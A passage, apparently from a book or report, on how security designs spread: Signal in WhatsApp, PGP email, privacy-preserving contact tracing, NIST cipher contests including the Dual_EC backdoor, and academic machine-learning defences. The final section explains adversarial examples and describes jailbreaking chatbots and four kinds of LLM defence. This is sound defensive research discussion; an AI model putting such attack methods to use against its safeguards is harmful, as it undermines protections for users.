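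Brian Acton, one of WhatsApp's two founders, championed the protocol there. In *Taking Back Our Privacy*, Wiener's *New Yorker* profile of Marlinspike, Acton recalls being impressed by Marlinspike's technical vision and by how much he got done. The two met in late 2013, a few months after Snowden's revelations, which The Next Web (2014) described as the main reason for the growing demand for encrypted services. Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014, shortly before the joint work began, and allowed that work to go ahead.

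In November 2014 Marlinspike, posting as moxie0 (2014), announced in *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption* that the two groups had worked together for half a year. WhatsApp's Android app was already encrypting billions of messages a day, but it did not yet encrypt group chats, photos or videos. He praised Acton and WhatsApp's engineers for their "considerable time and effort". The work took almost another year and a half to finish. *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016) lists seven kinds of phone, including old Nokias and BlackBerrys, on which the app now encrypted every message and call.

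WhatsApp did not publish a budget, but *Wired* reported in 2016 that about 15 of its roughly 50 engineers had worked on encryption. If all 15 had worked on nothing else for two years, the total would be 30 person-years, not much more than the original proof of seL4 took. That was a small effort for a service with a billion users but would have been a very large one for Open Whisper Systems.

WhatsApp had the free code and direct help from the people who wrote it. Marlinspike worked at WhatsApp through 2015, so he was partly an insider for a while. The company could not have worked from a written specification, because Perrin released one only in November 2016, seven months after the rollout was complete.

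Because WhatsApp controlled every copy of its app, it could also solve the problem Ozment and Schechter had found with signed email, where recipients can't safely reject unsigned messages. Once the app detected that a contact could receive encrypted messages, it would no longer send that person unencrypted ones, so an attacker couldn't force the conversation back to plain text. Old versions of the app would eventually expire, and the new ones would then accept only encrypted messages.

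### Three companies that left encryption off

Other large companies soon adopted the protocol. Facebook Messenger began offering it in July 2016, Google's Allo in September 2016 and Microsoft's Skype in January 2018. But as Increment points out, users of all three had to start a special private conversation to use it. Of the major services that adopted the protocol, only WhatsApp encrypted everything by default.

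The difference probably came from how much encryption disrupted each app. Allo's assistant read conversations to suggest replies, and Messenger stored them on its servers so that people could open them on any computer. Encryption interfered with both features, but it disrupted WhatsApp less because WhatsApp normally deleted messages from its servers after delivery. Facebook owned both WhatsApp and Messenger, yet Messenger did not start making encryption the default until December 2023, seven years after it first offered the protocol. Facebook had to rebuild message storage first, and several governments had asked it to delay because encryption would make child abuse harder to detect.

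Marlinspike tried to stop companies from using the protocol's name for weaker versions. Posting as moxie in *Double Ratchet spec*, he replied to Perrin's announcement of the specification and explained that the Signal trademark would let the group reserve the name for software that followed its choices and stayed up to date. A trademark gives an outsider some control over a design after releasing the code, but it cannot make a company enable it.

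Outsiders also find it hard to check what a company has done with their design. Feisty Duck's *Messaging encryption has come a long way but falls short* reported in February 2026 that a US lawsuit alleged WhatsApp's encryption was a sham. In Cryptography Engineering's *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*, the cryptographer Matthew Green agreed with those who considered the allegation unsupported. He disclosed that Facebook had once paid him for about two weeks' work on Messenger's encryption. WhatsApp does not publish its app's source code, so researchers who want to test such claims have to reverse-engineer the app.

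### Why email has not followed

PGP, a free program released in 1991, lets people encrypt email. Each user creates a public key and a private key. To write to Bob, Alice must get Bob's public key, check that it is really his and encrypt the message with it.

Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, credit Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar with the first formal user study of secure email, in 1999. Whitten and Tygar asked 12 experienced email users to play volunteers on a political campaign and send their teammates a secret message. After 90 minutes, only four had signed and encrypted the message correctly. Three had accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe the program had encrypted it automatically. Seven encrypted messages with their own public keys, so nobody else could read the messages.

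Ruoti and colleagues later tested Mailvelope, a newer PGP tool that works inside webmail. They asked ten pairs of students to exchange encrypted messages. Only one pair succeeded, after 45 minutes, and one of its members had studied this kind of cryptography before. Seven pairs made the same mistake as Whitten and Tygar's participants and used the sender's own key. One student said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." Twenty students at one university cannot represent all email users, but young people who use computers every day should have found the task easier than most.

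Usage figures from another university support this. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) found that senders had encrypted only 0.06 per cent of about 81 million emails. Even people who had exchanged S/MIME certificates encrypted only about 3 per cent of their messages to each other. Most of them had done the difficult part but still had to choose encryption for each message, so better key management alone would not have made encryption common.

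WhatsApp's users never had to handle keys. The company's servers give each phone the public keys of its contacts, and encryption is always on. This requires some trust in WhatsApp, which could hand out a false key. Two users can detect a false key by comparing a 60-digit code, but they can start talking without doing so.

No single company can make the same change for email, because thousands of organisations run mail servers and people read their mail in many programs. If Google encrypted all mail sent from Gmail, recipients elsewhere could not read it. Google could still have encrypted mail between Gmail users. It announced a PGP extension for Chrome in 2014 but never turned it into a finished product. End-to-end encryption would also prevent Gmail's servers from searching messages and checking their contents for spam, so the lack of one company in control only partly explains why email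 has not changed.

### Whether open networks can catch up

Marlinspike considered central control essential. In Signal's *Reflections*, he argued that federated services, which many independent organisations run together, stop changing. He thought his own email would probably never have end-to-end encryption, whereas WhatsApp had given it to over a billion people "with a single software update". His progress reports describe a slower process, with many updates over more than a year, but WhatsApp could schedule every one itself.

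Matrix, a federated messaging network, disputed Marlinspike's conclusion in *On privacy versus freedom* (2020). Matrix had adopted the double ratchet partly because it hoped to connect to other apps that used it, but Marlinspike declined to connect Signal. In 2020 Matrix turned on encryption by default for new private conversations, so a federated network can make such a change, though federation makes it harder. *Concealing for Freedom*, a study based on interviews with developers, notes that many older Matrix apps became incompatible during the transition.

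Google could encrypt conversations within its own messaging app without anyone's permission, but encrypting those with iPhone users took years of negotiation. In 2020, it began using the Signal protocol to encrypt conversations between users of its app over RCS, the phone industry's replacement for text messages. Apple added RCS to iPhones in 2024, but messages between iPhones and Android phones had no end-to-end encryption. In March 2025, the industry published a common standard for encrypting them, based on a newer protocol from the IETF, and Apple promised to support it.

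A gatekeeper can also spread an outsider's design to other companies. European law now requires WhatsApp to let rival messengers connect to it. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WhatsApp now supports messages with third parties* reports that Meta (formerly Facebook) prefers these messengers to use the Signal protocol and accepts another protocol only if the rival shows that it is equally secure.

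### Contact tracing without a central list

In spring 2020, governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones can detect each other by Bluetooth, a short-range radio, but a careless design would give the government a record of who had met whom. At the start of April, researchers from several European universities, led by Carmela Troncoso of EPFL in Switzerland, published DP-3T, a design meant to prevent this.

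In its simplest version, each phone creates a secret key every day and generates a series of random-looking identifiers from it. The phone broadcasts one identifier at a time and switches to a new one about every 15 minutes, so that nobody can use an identifier to follow the phone. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive.

Suppose Bob sits beside Alice on a train for 20 minutes, and his phone stores two of her identifiers. Three days later Alice tests positive. With her permission, her phone uploads its keys for the five days when she could have infected others. Bob's phone downloads the keys, regenerates all 480 identifiers from them, finds the two it stored and warns him. The server receives no record that Alice and Bob met. In a centralised system, Alice's phone would upload the identifiers it had received, and the server would determine whom to warn.

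Apple and Google announced their joint system on 10 April and released it on 20 May. Like DP-3T, it used changing identifiers and matched them on the phone. The main difference was that DP-3T's simplest version calculated each day's key from the previous one, while the companies' final version created a new random key every day. Members of the DP-3T team helped build the Swiss app, one of the first to use the system.

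The speed of the announcement is a reason to doubt that DP-3T caused it. Two companies could hardly have designed a system and agreed on it in a week, and their engineers had started work in March. Since 2019, Apple had used changing Bluetooth identifiers to find lost devices, and American university groups published similar contact-tracing designs at about the same time as DP-3T. The academics may have influenced the details, but the companies would probably have built something similar without them.

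Their influence on governments is easier to see. Around 300 scientists signed an open letter on 20 April warning against centralised systems. Germany had planned to use one but dropped the plan six days later.

### How control of Bluetooth decided the matter

Apple limits an app's use of Bluetooth when the app isn't open on the screen, partly to save battery power and partly to stop apps from tracking people. This was an obstacle for governments that wanted a centralised app, because contact tracing has to keep working when the app isn't open. Apple and Google's system removed this limit, but only for health authorities' apps that matched contacts on the phone and did not collect location data.

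Britain tried to work around the limit. In a test on the Isle of Wight, its centralised app detected 75 per cent of nearby Android phones but only 4 per cent of iPhones. A version based on the companies' system detected 99 per cent of both, although it was poor at estimating distance. The government abandoned the centralised app in June 2020. France asked Apple to lift the restriction, and when Apple refused, France launched its app anyway. The app warned only 14 people in its first three weeks, though infections were also low at the time.

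Singapore avoided Apple's restrictions by giving residents small Bluetooth devices to carry, which let it keep its centralised system. Most of the population took part after the government began to require the app or device for entry to many public places. In January 2021 the government admitted that police could use the data in criminal investigations, the kind of misuse that DP-3T's designers had feared.

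The companies' rules therefore protected privacy, but they also let two American firms overrule elected governments on public health. Some health officials had good reasons to want central data, such as seeing where infections were spreading. A gatekeeper with this power could also impose a worse design, and outsiders have little say in its decision.

### Adoption and infections

Apple and Google put their system on most of the world's smartphones within weeks, but it stayed off until the user turned it on, which in most countries meant installing the national app. The design was deployed faster than any other in this history, though it did not become the default.

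A contact-tracing app's effect on health also depended on how many people installed it, how quickly they got test results and whether they stayed at home after a warning. In England and Wales, about 28 per cent of people used the app in late 2020. Wymant and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2021, used a model based on the number of warnings and how often people obeyed them to estimate that the app had prevented about 284,000 infections in three months. When they compared similar neighbouring areas with different levels of use, they estimated about 594,000.

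The larger estimate may be too high, because people who install such an app may be more careful in other ways. Some of the researchers had advised the health service on the app, so they had an interest in its success. Even if both figures are right, they measure the benefit of having an app, not the benefit of matching contacts on the phone. A centralised app with the same access to Bluetooth might have prevented as many infections.

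### How much credit the outsiders deserve

The table sets the cases against the eight conditions.

| Condition | Signal protocol in WhatsApp | PGP email | Private contact tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | Yes | Little until correspondents use it too | Yes for the companies, mainly goodwill |
| Low safety cost | Yes | No | Yes for the companies |
| Compatibility | Yes | Partial | Yes |
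| Free usable code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few gatekeepers | Yes, only one | No | Yes, only two |
| Inside champion | Yes, a founder | None with enough influence | Yes, at both companies |
| Trigger event | Snowden | Snowden | The pandemic |
| Mandate | No | No | Yes, from Apple and Google to app makers |

PGP and the Signal protocol both had free code and the same trigger event, so neither factor can explain why WhatsApp users got encryption and email users did not. The differences between the two cases all favored adoption of the Signal protocol, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

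Marlinspike attributed his group's prospects to open-source software, open protocols and simple libraries, while Acton praised Marlinspike's ability. Both explanations are plausible, but neither accounts for why Facebook, Google and Microsoft used the same protocol and left it off by default. People who work hard on a successful project also tend to notice their own contribution more than the circumstances that helped, which for WhatsApp included servers that did not need to keep messages.

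WhatsApp might have encrypted its messages without Marlinspike. Apple's iMessage had used end-to-end encryption since 2011, and according to *Wired*, WhatsApp's founders had begun adding encryption in 2013 and increased their efforts after he contacted them. His group probably made the encryption better and brought it to users sooner, but nobody can say by how many years. Acton evidently valued the work. After leaving WhatsApp, he put $50 million into a nonprofit that he and Marlinspike launched in 2018 to develop Signal.

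Signal and contact tracing are also famous because companies adopted them so quickly, so we can't tell from them how often similar efforts fail. Marlinspike's latest effort avoids this problem because it became public before its outcome was known. In 2026 he announced that he would bring the privacy technology of Confer, his encrypted AI chat service, to Meta's AI assistant. Alec Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* quotes his promise to "do the same thing again, for AI chat".

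## Open competitions and government mandates in cryptography

Brian Acton chose the Signal protocol after meeting its inventor and admiring his work, but few companies can choose encryption that way. Most buyers can't tell a weak cipher from a strong one, because both turn text into gibberish. Anderson's experience with the Common Criteria suggests that letting the seller pick the tester does little to help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has had more success with open contests, in which anyone may submit a design, NIST publishes the entries, and competitors try to break one another's designs.

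### How AES won

In the 1990s the US government's standard cipher was DES, which dated from 1977. Its keys were only 56 bits long, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours by trying possible keys. Many cryptographers also distrusted DES because the NSA, which intercepts communications for the US government, had secretly advised on its design.

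In 1997, NIST announced a contest to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a replacement for the Data Encryption Standard. Fifteen teams from universities and companies entered. Each had to supply a full specification and working code, and promise to make its design royalty-free if it won. At the first conference, in August 1998, cryptographers in the audience found a flaw in Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, during the questions after its presentation. NIST chose five finalists the next year. It picked Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000 and published it as the standard in 2001.

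Nobody had broken any of the five finalists, so speed mattered a lot. Serpent, which Anderson helped design, had a larger safety margin but was slower in software. When NIST polled people at its last AES conference, 86 favoured Rijndael and 59 Serpent.

A company that adopts the winner gets a design that rivals eager to find flaws have attacked for years. It also gets free code and protection from patent claims, which a university group can rarely offer. In the later contest for post-quantum cryptography, NIST negotiated licences with outside patent holders whose claims might have covered the winning design for key agreement. Finally, the company can name an approved standard to its auditors, so an engineer who picks AES doesn't have to defend the choice. US agencies may buy only encryption products that a laboratory has tested against NIST's approved list, and banks and hospitals often copy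 that rule.

AES now encrypts much of the world's web traffic, and Intel has built instructions for it into its processors since 2010. NIST's endorsement probably helped. Serpent was also free and had survived the same attacks, yet hardly anyone uses it outside a few disk-encryption programs. But Rijndael, the cipher that became AES, was also faster, so the comparison doesn't show how much winning mattered. Other ciphers have spread without winning a NIST contest. Google put ChaCha20, by the American cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, into Chrome and Android because it ran faster on phones whose processors lacked AES instructions. Contests matter most to companies that have no cryptographers of their own to judge a design.

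### SIKE and the limits of public attack

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two older methods computers use to agree on keys and sign data. In 2016, NIST opened a contest for replacements. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) counts 82 submissions. NIST picked four of them in 2022 and published standards for three of those four in August 2024.

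One candidate, SIKE, attracted interest because its keys were small. Its smallest version had public keys of 330 bytes, compared with 800 for the eventual winner. SIKE hid a secret path between two elliptic curves, but it also revealed where the path took certain points so that the other party could complete the calculation. In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round. About four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven showed how to recover the secret path from those points using a theorem from 1997. Their program broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

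Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on real users' connections, but the break did not expose those users. They had combined SIKE with X25519, an older elliptic-curve method also by Bernstein, so an attacker had to break both. This combination, called a hybrid, lets an adopter try a new design without relying on it alone. Signal combines its two ratchets in much the same way.

The contest narrowly kept SIKE out of the standards. Researchers had published the method behind SIKE in 2011, and the design had survived more than four years of the contest. A company that trusted SIKE because it had lasted three rounds would have been wrong. Most weak designs fail sooner. When NIST asked for more signature designs, it received 40. Researchers had completely broken ten of them by February 2024, seven months after NIST published the designs. Survival is therefore better evidence that a design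 resists known kinds of attack than that it resists new ones.

### What ML-KEM does

Kyber won the competition for key agreement, and NIST renamed it ML-KEM. Its designers worked at universities and companies in eight countries. ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors.

Suppose a browser picks the secret numbers 7 and 12, and keeps only the last two digits of every result. It publishes three equations whose right-hand sides are each off by one:

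- 31x + 45y ≈ 58
- 62x + 18y ≈ 49
- 20x + 83y ≈ 37

To send the browser a 1, a server adds up some of the equations, say the first and third, which gives 51x + 28y ≈ 95. It then adds 50 to the right-hand side, which wraps around at 100 to give 45, and sends 51, 28 and 45. The browser puts its secret values of x and y into 51x + 28y and gets 93. Subtracting 93 from 45, again wrapping around at 100, leaves 52, which is close to 50, so the message was a 1. To send a 0, the server would have left out the 50, and the browser would have got 2.

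The errors in the equations prevent an eavesdropper from finding the secret with school algebra. An eavesdropper could still find two unknowns by trying every pair, but ML-KEM-768, the version that browsers use, has 768 unknowns, too many to guess this way. Mathematicians can restate the problem as finding the nearest point in a lattice, a regular grid of many dimensions. ML-KEM generates its equations from a repeating pattern to keep its keys small. FrodoKEM, a competitor without the pattern, needed public keys of more than 9,000 bytes.

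### Why key agreement spread and signatures did not

HTTPS uses key agreement for encryption and signatures for certificates. NIST's main standard for signatures is ML-DSA, which also relies on lattices. The table compares both standards with the older algorithms. Its figures for use come from two sources. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) gives the share of human connections to Cloudflare. Westerbaan's *The road ahead to a fully post-quantum Internet* (2026) found no post-quantum certificates on the public web in May.

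| Algorithm | Purpose | Public key (bytes) | Reply or signature (bytes) | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | Key agreement | 32 | 32 | Most of the other 27%, plus the hybrid |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key agreement | 1,184 | 1,088 | 73%, in a hybrid with X25519 |
| ECDSA P-256 | Signatures | 64 | 64 | Very common |
| RSA-2048 | Signatures | 256 | 256 | Very common |
| ML-DSA-44 | Signatures | 1,312 | 2,420 | None on the public web in May |

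Key agreement with ML-KEM adds about 2,200 bytes to a new connection. Signatures add far more, because a first visit to a website may involve five of them and two public keys. Together these take up 448 bytes if all use ECDSA and 14,724 if all use ML-DSA-44. Cloudflare estimated that 9,000 extra bytes would make setting up a connection about 15 per cent slower, and some network equipment fails when the certificates exceed 10,000 bytes. Chrome's developers set a limit of 10 per cent on the slowdown, the same figure that Szekeres and colleagues suggested for memory defences. Chrome's developers measured a 4 per cent slowdown from key agreement alone.

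Size only partly explains the difference. Post-quantum key agreement is useful now because it protects traffic that a spy records today and tries to decrypt later with a quantum computer. Post-quantum signatures protect nothing until such a computer exists, because nobody can forge a signature for a connection that has already ended. Even then, a browser that still accepts certificates with older signatures remains open to a forged one. Westerbaan notes that large systems usually can't stop accepting the older certificates. Ozment and Schechter described the same problem with signed email.

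Key agreement also needed fewer parties to change. Browsers and servers each add support through an ordinary software update. A connection uses ML-KEM if both sides support it and the old method if not. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for nearly a fifth of websites, turned on post-quantum key agreement for essentially all its customers in 2022. Chrome made it the default on desktop computers in March 2024, five months before NIST published the final standard. The share of visitors' connections to Cloudflare that used post-quantum encryption rose from less than 2 per cent at the start of 2024 to more than half by October 2025.

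A comparison within Cloudflare's network supports this explanation. For many sites, Cloudflare must make a second connection, to the site's own server. In 2025 only 3.7 per cent of those servers supported ML-KEM. The algorithm and the free code were the same for both connections, but a few browser makers control most visitors' software, while thousands of administrators each manage their own server. Some of those servers are also old and hard to upgrade, so the number of decision-makers may not explain the whole difference in adoption.

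Certificates involve even more organisations. Certificate authorities need new signing hardware and audits, browser makers must agree to accept the result, and servers need two certificates so that older browsers still work. There are also too many options. Westerbaan listed 45 variants that a certificate could use, including 18 hybrids, and a browser and a website that adopt different ones get no protection. Key agreement avoided this problem because nearly everyone settled on the same hybrid.

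Even the "simple update" to key agreement took years to prepare. Google ran its first experiment in 2016, but some network equipment assumed that a browser's opening message would fit in a single packet, and broke when it didn't. Chrome's staff had to contact the manufacturers one by one. Cloudflare thinks Chrome could have moved about five years sooner without this problem. The contest had tested the mathematics thoroughly, but finding the faulty equipment required access to millions of real connections.

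Google and Cloudflare are now redesigning certificates to need fewer signatures. In a Merkle tree certificate, the authority arranges many certificates in a tree of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, and signs only the top. The browser gets the signed top separately and reuses it. Each website proves that its certificate is in the tree by sending one hash per level. A tree of a million certificates has 20 levels, so at 32 bytes per hash the proof takes 640 bytes. The server still has to make one ML-DSA signature for each connection.

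### Deadlines and the announcements of late 2026

Governments set deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography long before most organisations had started. In 2022 the NSA told operators of US national security systems to switch between 2030 and 2033, and the federal government set 2035 as its general target. Australia chose 2030, Britain chose 2035, and the European Union set some deadlines in 2030 and others in 2035. Cloudflare's *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* describes further binding requirements for US federal systems.

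These mandates can't explain most of the growth in ML-KEM use, since they did not bind Chrome's ordinary users and their deadlines were years away. They matter more for equipment that nobody would otherwise replace. A manufacturer that upgrades its firewall to keep the US government as a customer will usually sell the same model to everyone else.

At the end of November 2026 Anthropic published results that its AI model had found on the lattice problems behind the new standards. They included a quantum attack on some lattice problems that have the kind of repeating pattern ML-KEM uses. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), the attacks need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers nonetheless expect the attacks to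 improve.

Within days of that news, which might have given companies a reason to wait, the NSA gave them a stronger reason to hurry. On 2 December it urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the change. Its announcement, which *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes at length, cited recent discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day, although US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

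The announcements changed several timetables. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare (2026) brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. The announcements were a trigger event much like Firesheep, except that Firesheep let anyone see the attack work. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld their methods and have not named the affected algorithms, so other companies have to act without being able to check the claims.

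Nobody has yet measured how the December warnings affected what people use, and the effect will be hard to separate from changes already under way. The post-quantum share of Cloudflare's connections rose from just over 65 per cent in April 2026 to 73 per cent in December, or about one point a month, before the warnings. The company had set its 2029 target that spring, in response to progress in quantum computing. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reported the certificate plan in September, so the certificates will be poor evidence of what the warnings achieved. A sudden rise in post-quantum use among customers' own servers would be better evidence, because those servers have been slow to change.

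The official advice may not help those customers much. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) describes a tension between the NSA's urgent tone and its six-step list, which begins with an inventory of all the cryptography an organisation uses. A year earlier, Cloudflare had warned that such inventories can become a goal in themselves.

| Condition | AES | ML-KEM in web connections | ML-DSA in web certificates |
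|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | Yes | Yes, against recording | None yet |
| Low safety cost | Yes | Yes | No, because of size |
| Compatibility | Yes, once both ends support it | Yes, after equipment repairs | Partial |
| Free usable code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few gatekeepers | Partly | Yes | Partly, since authorities and servers must change too |
| Inside champion | At many companies | Yes, at Google and Cloudflare | Yes, at Google and Cloudflare |
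| Trigger event | The cracking of DES | None before it became the default | The warnings of December 2026 |
| Mandate | For US agencies | For governments and their suppliers | For governments and their suppliers |

### When the endorsed design is a bad one

An official endorsement can spread a bad design as easily as a good one. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption keys come from. The NSA had supplied one of them, Dual_EC, which used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. On such a curve, multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s and repeats two steps:

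1. It multiplies P by s and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as the new s.
2. It multiplies Q by the new s and outputs all but 16 bits of the horizontal coordinate of that result.

If whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, they can take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover the point sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, whose coordinate is the generator's next secret. They can then predict every later "random" number, and so the keys.

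In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the elliptic-curve points in Dual_EC, a random number generator in a NIST standard, could have kept a secret that would let them predict its output. The NSA had not explained how it chose the points, and Dual_EC was far slower than the alternatives. Yet the security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used software library. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included this choice. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In September 2013, after newspapers described Snowden's documents on the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption standards, NIST advised against using Dual_EC. NIST later removed it from the standard.

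Someone other than the NSA also appears to have exploited the design. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own value for Q. In 2015 the company disclosed unauthorised changes to its software, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, which could have let them decrypt customers' traffic.

A milder effect of official lists is that they can lead developers to implement a method that evidently nobody wants. OpenSSL, a free encryption library, included Dual_EC in its version for government use because a sponsor wanted every method in the standard. Its developers discovered in 2013 that a bug had prevented Dual_EC from ever working, and no user had complained.

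NIST standardized Dual_EC without an open contest, so no rival teams stood to gain by breaking it, and NIST kept it after outsiders had published the problem. Contests reduce the risk of a flawed standard, but NIST still chooses the winner, and it consults the NSA. Bernstein has argued that NIST overestimated the security of the smallest version of ML-KEM, and he has sued for records of the NSA's role. He helped design both winning and losing entries, so he knows the contest well but is not neutral.

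Companies that use ML-KEM in a hybrid with X25519 do not have to settle that argument, because if ML-KEM had a hidden flaw, an attacker would still have to break X25519, which spread without NIST's help. But X25519 is an elliptic-curve method, and Cloudflare's chief executive, whom Tsai quotes, has advised people to assume that the newly found weaknesses affect anything using elliptic curves or RSA. If he is right, the hybrid protects less against a mistake by NIST than its users had expected.

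## Academic defences in machine learning: experiments and practitioner surveys

Companies that need a cipher can use the one that survived NIST's contest, but they have no comparable set of tested defences for machine-learning models. Researchers have published hundreds of defences, but other researchers soon broke many of them. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing withstood attacks but saw little adoption. Differential privacy, which protects people whose data an organisation collects, has been used in Chrome, the iPhone and the US census, but much less in large language models.

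### Training on the worst case

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which an image classifier turns into a score for each possible label. If an attacker alters every number slightly, and each change adds only 0.001 to the score for "dog", that score rises by about 3. That may be enough for the model to label a cat as a dog, although a person would see no difference in the picture.

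Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the defence as one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for a change δ, within a limit such as 8 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, that makes the loss as large as possible. The trainer looks for the weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over all the pictures, as small as possible.

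Nobody can compute the worst case exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. They started from a random change within the limit and took seven small steps, each time moving every number in the direction that would raise the loss. They then trained the model on the altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the trained model was right 45.8 per cent of the time under their strongest attack, compared with about zero for an ordinary model. But accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent, which means the trained model made more than two and a half times as many mistakes on them.

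Training also took much longer. Each of the seven steps requires about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so seven steps plus the update require about eight times as much. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured 5,418 minutes for this method and 780 for ordinary training. They noticed that the calculation used to update the weights can also show how to alter the picture, with almost no extra computation. By training on each batch of pictures several times in a row and using every pass for both purposes, they cut the time to 785 minutes with about the same protection.

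Shafahi and colleagues also needed far less equipment for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They used four graphics processors for about two days, while one earlier team had used 128. *Fast is better than free* (2020) still described this as slow, because ordinary training could take only minutes on the small pictures and hours on ImageNet.

Academics had removed most of the extra training time within about three years, but the loss of accuracy remained. The version that took 785 minutes to train correctly classified 86 per cent of unaltered pictures, compared with 95 per cent for an ordinary model. A company using it would have had to explain the extra mistakes to customers who had probably never faced an attack.

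### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training does not prove that a cleverer attack will fail. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives such a proof for small changes to a picture. Its method adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

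Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading label comes up with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. Then no change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64. A radius of 1 would cover a change of the full 255 steps to one pixel, or of 8 steps to each of a thousand pixels.

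More noise extends the guarantee to a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard network of the same type classifies about 76 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. The best system for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67 per cent, and provably right within that radius on 49 per cent. For a radius of 3, the figures fell to 44 and 12 per cent. The system also has to classify many copies of every picture for as long as the product is in use, whereas adversarial training adds work only during training.

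### Defences that later attacks broke

Companies may have ignored academic defences because so many of them failed. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The next year, Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine new defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on hiding the direction in which the loss rises. This hindered attacks that search for adversarial examples step by step, but the examples still existed. The researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

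This is a good explanation of why those particular defences were neglected, and their failure probably made companies warier of the rest. But it can't explain why adversarial training spread so little, since that was among the few defences to survive, or why randomised smoothing was neglected, since no attack can break a correct proof.

Language models then changed the problem, because an attacker who wants a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon can type anything and doesn't have to keep the request similar to an innocent one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers also cannot write down a formula for a "harmful" answer, so the maximum in Mądry's formula and the radius in Cohen's have no obvious equivalent. Two of the four work at Anthropic and two at ETH Zurich. They consider even the original problem of small changes to pictures largely unsolved.

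Rando and colleagues describe four kinds of defence for language models. Developers train models on attacks that have already succeeded, train them against simulated disturbances to their internal calculations, add separate classifiers to catch harmful text, or alter the input at random. The first two descend from adversarial training and the last resembles smoothing, but none offers a guarantee like smoothing's. Some researchers reply that combining several imperfect defences may make successful attacks rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such combinations protect users, but warn that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

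### What companies feared

Surveys suggest that most companies did not see adversarial examples as a problem for them. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than a thousand employees, and asked which attack would hurt most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Only two chose adversarial examples, and none chose the physical kind, such as a doctored road sign. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

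Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, but the findings and the table both give 22 out of 25.) Free software for testing models against adversarial examples already existed, but only five organisations had a working knowledge of the subject and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Ten bought machine learning as a service, and at least one organisation interviewed expected its supplier to handle security.

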